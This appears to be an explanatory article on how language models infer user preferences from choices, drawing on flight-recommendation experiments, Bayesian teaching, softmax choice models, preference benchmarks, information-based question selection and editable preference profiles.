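The next three flights are D (price 0.2, duration 0.8), E (0.3, 0.5) and F (0.9, 0.1). On the average weights, D scores −0.40, E −0.425 and F −0.925, so the assistant recommends D. The user picks E. A "price only" user would have picked D, so the assistant is now certain that this user cares about price twice as much as time. Its recommendation was wrong, but the user's earlier choices gave it no reason to recommend E over D.

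### What language models did with the same evidence

After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the models on 100 new sets of three flights. They also had 720 people play the assistant, each with one of 48 simulated users. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Right after round 1 | Right after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
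| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

The Bayesian Assistant does not reach 100% because five picks rarely reveal all of a user's preferences. Most of the language models made little use of anything after the first pick. Gemma's recommendations changed little when the researchers gave it 30 rounds instead of five, told it to reason step by step, or described the flights in plain numbers.

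The models erred partly because they had trouble applying what they had inferred about the user. The researchers asked each model to rate the user's preferences, then calculated the best flight from those ratings instead of letting the model choose. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 48% and Gemini's from 51% to 57%. When they gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user and let it recommend a flight, it was right only 38% of the time.

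Many of the people seem to have relied on a simple rule, such as recommending the cheapest flight. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the same behavior in language models.

### Learning from a teacher that guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each type of user. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user then picked. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, many of which were wrong. These are the results for Gemma.

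| Training | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels, round 5 | Web shopping, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The model never trained on hotels or shopping. The hotel task closely resembles the flight task, but the shopping task uses descriptions of real products and users with goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt in a certain size. Listing all the possible shoppers would be hard, so a method that carries over from flights is useful. Training directly on shopping conversations still did better, at 84%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also learned more from the guesses than from the correct answers on all three tasks.

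The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, though sometimes wrong, teach a model more than correct answers do, because early in a conversation the correct answer depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. Suppose that, of all the users who fit the picks so far, 60% would take one flight and 40% another. The examples with correct answers then recommend the first flight in some conversations and the second in others, and nothing in the conversations explains the difference. The Bayesian Assistant makes the same recommendation every time, so a network can learn to reproduce it from the picks alone.

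This is probably part of the explanation, but a network could average out the variation in the correct answers if it had enough examples. The researchers saw no significant improvement when they trained on more conversations.

The researchers did rule out two other explanations. One was that the Bayesian Assistant's errors helped by stopping Gemma from memorising its examples. To test this, they trained Gemma on correct answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, roughly the Bayesian Assistant's own error rate, and Gemma reached only 45%. The other was that the Bayesian Assistant helped because it started with the right prior, since all the simulated users were equally common. When the researchers gave it a prior that was the opposite of Gemma's own expectations, Gemma still reached 66%. The benefit therefore comes mostly from training on guesses that follow the evidence.

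Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers also trained simple decoders to estimate, from each version's internal activity, the probability the Bayesian Assistant would assign to each preference. These estimates were more accurate for the version trained on guesses.

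They then entered these decoded beliefs into the exact decision rule. The network trained on guesses already performed about as well as its beliefs allowed. The other network failed to use some of the information in its beliefs when making recommendations. Transferring beliefs from the first network to the second closed only part of the gap, so Bayesian teaching appears to improve both what a network infers and how it uses those inferences.

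### When people's choices contradict their ratings

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with real people, who, unlike simulated users, can pick a flight by mistake. They asked 500 people to rate how they felt about each feature and then to choose from five sets of flights. They told participants to choose in line with their ratings and to think for at least 30 seconds.

The Bayesian Assistant and the trained models were much less accurate with real people than with simulated users, mainly because people's choices did not always match their ratings. The original language models were more accurate with real people. Gemma, for example, was right about 60% of the time, compared with 37% for simulated users. These models did well from the start because their initial predictions matched most people's preference for cheap flights, but they did not improve as they saw more of a person's choices.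 The trained models did improve, and those trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses were more accurate than the Assistant itself.

The four types of user above show how a model can outperform its teacher. Suppose the user cares about price twice as much as time but picks C in the first round by mistake. The mistake is easy to make because C's score of −0.60 is only slightly below A's −0.55. The user then picks E from the second set, as before. The third set has G (price 0.1, duration 0.8), H (0.6, 0.2) and a poor third flight (0.9, 0.5), and the user picks G. The table compares the Bayesian Assistant with one that uses the softmax rule with β = 10.

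| After the user picks | Bayesian Assistant: "both equally" | Bayesian Assistant: "price twice as much" (true) | Softmax: "both equally" | Softmax: "price twice as much" (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, by mistake | 100% | 0% | 59% | 33% |
| E | 100% | 0% | 69% | 30% |
| G | Undefined | Undefined | 40% | 56% |

The slip rules out the true type, and no later evidence can restore it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The pick of G then rules out the only type left. No type fits all three picks, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. With a finite β, the slip is less likely than the right choice but still possible, so the true type keeps some probability and is again the most probable by the third pick.

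The Bayesian Assistant's all-or-nothing likelihood is the softmax rule with an infinite β, which fits the simulated users perfectly but fits real people badly. The result with real users is therefore evidence against that choice model rather than against exact Bayesian inference, and an exact assistant with a finite β would have been a fairer comparison. The trained networks only approximate the Bayesian Assistant, so an unexpected choice probably shifts their recommendations without ruling anything out. In simulations where users chose wrongly 10% to 60% of the time, the trained Gemma again did better than the Bayesian Assistant.

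Some of the contradictions may not have been mistakes. In Qiu and colleagues' example flights, each step on the price scale is $90 and each step on the duration scale is 1 hour 57 minutes. Under the model, a user with equally strong preferences for cheap flights and short ones should therefore pay up to $90 to save that much time. Someone who rates both preferences as strong and then pays $150 to save two hours has contradicted the model's interpretation of the ratings, but may not have contradicted their own preferences. A softmax assistant would treat this choice as noise, although the person might make the same trade every time.

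### Do newer models do better?

The models in the flight experiment are now well behind the best available. A current model that can write and run code could probably program the Bayesian Assistant, since the task has only 624 types of user and a known rule for how they choose. Inferring preferences from ordinary life is harder, because nobody can list all the types of people or give the rule for how they choose.

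*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on a task of this kind. Forty-two people logged their meals, work, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days, and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers filled gaps in the logs with invented events. These make up about half of all the events, and some hint at the person's answers. The models read the logs and predicted the answers.

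| What the model had | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing among four options) | 25% |
| The full log | 55.0% |
| The full log, a personal profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers | 73.2% |

Longer logs and larger models both helped, so the newer models make some use of additional evidence. On the flight task, the Bayesian Assistant served as an ideal observer and scored 81%, but nobody knows what an ideal observer would score on these logs. Some of the missing 45 points may be impossible to recover from a month of logs.

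People also change their minds. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on changed and unchanged preferences, and every model did worse on the changed ones. The average drop was only 2.7 percentage points, but ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. When the models were wrong, they gave the outdated preference slightly more often than chance would predict.

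The Bayesian Assistant would handle such changes even worse, because it assumes that preferences are fixed. When a user's tastes change, it may have already ruled out their new preferences based on their earlier picks.

The two benchmarks show that frontier models still have difficulty inferring what a person wants from what they do. Neither benchmark repeats the flight task, so they don't show whether a 2026 frontier model would still stop learning after one pick.

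### Choosing the next question

The assistants in the flight task had to learn from whatever flights came up. When Qiu and colleagues instead selected sets of flights that would reveal a lot about the user, the Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect after five rounds. The researchers could select such sets because they already knew what the user wanted.

A system that doesn't know can still calculate how much it expects to learn from a question. It works out how uncertain it would be after each possible answer and averages the results:

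expected information = H(now) − [sum of P(answer) × H(after that answer) over every answer]

H measures uncertainty in bits. It is minus the sum of p × log₂ p over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each, so two equally likely possibilities give an H of one bit.

Suppose a travel assistant has no idea whether a user prefers morning or evening flights but is 95% sure they would rather save money than time. It expects the user to answer in line with their real preference 90% of the time.

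| Question | Uncertainty now | Average uncertainty afterwards | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morning flight or an evening flight, otherwise identical? | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| A cheap, slow flight or an expensive, fast one? | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 bits |

The assistant should ask about the time of day. But the ranking of the questions depends on the choice model, just as the inference does. If the user has never thought about departure times and would give the same answer only 60% of the time, the first question yields just 0.03 bits and the second is better. A system that assumes everyone has a settled preference about everything will use its questions on matters the user has no view about.

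The same calculation can decide what kind of question to ask. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that chooses among several kinds of question by expected information and uses a language model to word only the chosen question. The system can ask for comparisons, which it interprets with the Bradley–Terry model. It can also ask about rules, such as a refusal to fly before seven in the morning at any price, which no set of weights captures well.

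In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot watches someone demonstrate a task, then asks them to compare movements and tells them what to focus on. Suppose a person shows the robot how to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about distance from people, and asks the person to compare two movements while focusing on that distance. Its choice model has a separate β for each feature, and it sets β to zero for the features it has told the person to ignore.

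In simulations with few questions, the revised prior did up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In a study with real users, the prior and the instructions each helped, and they helped more together. But the simulated people followed the instructions perfectly. If a real person still lets the laptop influence their answer, the robot will attribute that influence to the distance from people.

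RLHF could need fewer labels from annotators if developers chose comparisons this way, but a standard reward model doesn't estimate how uncertain its scores are. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) add an approximate posterior over the reward model's last layer, which has only about 512 parameters. Their system then pairs the answer that looks best with either another strong answer or the one for which the result of the comparison is hardest to predict. On a mathematical test problem, an even mixture of the two strategies needed the fewest comparisons. They also report gains for a language model, though it had only 70 million parameters.

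Language models do not always judge well how much to ask a user. *AcCoRD* (2026) tested them on shopping and travel tasks in which users had not stated all their preferences or wanted something impossible. No model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of tasks. In the shopping tasks, the frontier models sent the user fewer than two messages on average. When the researchers prompted the models to reason about their own uncertainty, some weaker ones asked so many questions that they ran out of turns before finishing.

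### Letting people correct the inference

A person who can see what a system has inferred can correct it directly. Most preference models make this difficult because they store a person's tastes as thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. A choice between two films also doesn't show which of their many differences mattered.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a language model write reasons for choosing each of many options and then group the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as the emotional depth of a film. They match each dimension to a pattern in the numbers. After each choice, the person sees a few inferences in words, such as that they love highly emotional films. In one version, the person can keep or remove each inference, and in another, change its strength on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

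These corrections become a prior. The system looks for weights that explain the person's choices while staying close to the corrected values, and the developer decides how close they must stay. The person's later choices can therefore outweigh a correction that doesn't fit those choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Learning in terms of the named dimensions improved predictions of unseen choices, and people's edits could improve them further. People also preferred the resulting profiles and considered the predictions more accurate.

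A user's edit to their profile can be useful even if it makes predictions of their choices less accurate. If Alice, who kept ending up at the donut shop, changed her profile to favour the vegetarian café, the edit might make predictions of her lunches worse but would still be useful to a system that was helping her eat what she had planned. The developer has to decide whether to treat an edit as a forecast of what the user will choose or as a request about what to recommend, because the two call for different treatment when later choices disagree with the edit.

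### Learning from written descriptions

People can also describe their tastes before they have chosen anything. Many recommendation systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the records of users with similar histories. It works poorly for new users, who have almost no history. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) had already found that a language model given only a written description of users' tastes could compete with such systems for nearly new users.

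Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, found that predictions from written profiles were much better than collaborative filtering for new users and remained competitive as the users' histories grew. A language model could also reduce each profile to a short table of features that kept most of its predictive value and would be easier for someone to check. Combining the profiles, tables and histories gave the best predictions.

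It makes sense that users' descriptions of themselves and records of their choices complement each other. One sentence about a fear of flying at night can explain a pattern that would take many bookings to detect, while the bookings may reveal habits the traveller has never noticed. But some descriptions reveal more than others. In *JARVIS-Bench*, logs of people's behaviour improved predictions considerably more than their self-written profiles did.

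The system needs a likelihood for descriptions as well as choices, which means modelling what a person with given tastes would bother to write. A traveller who writes only "I hate early flights" probably also cares about price but thought it too obvious to mention. A system that assumes users don't care about anything they leave out could recommend a very expensive flight at noon.
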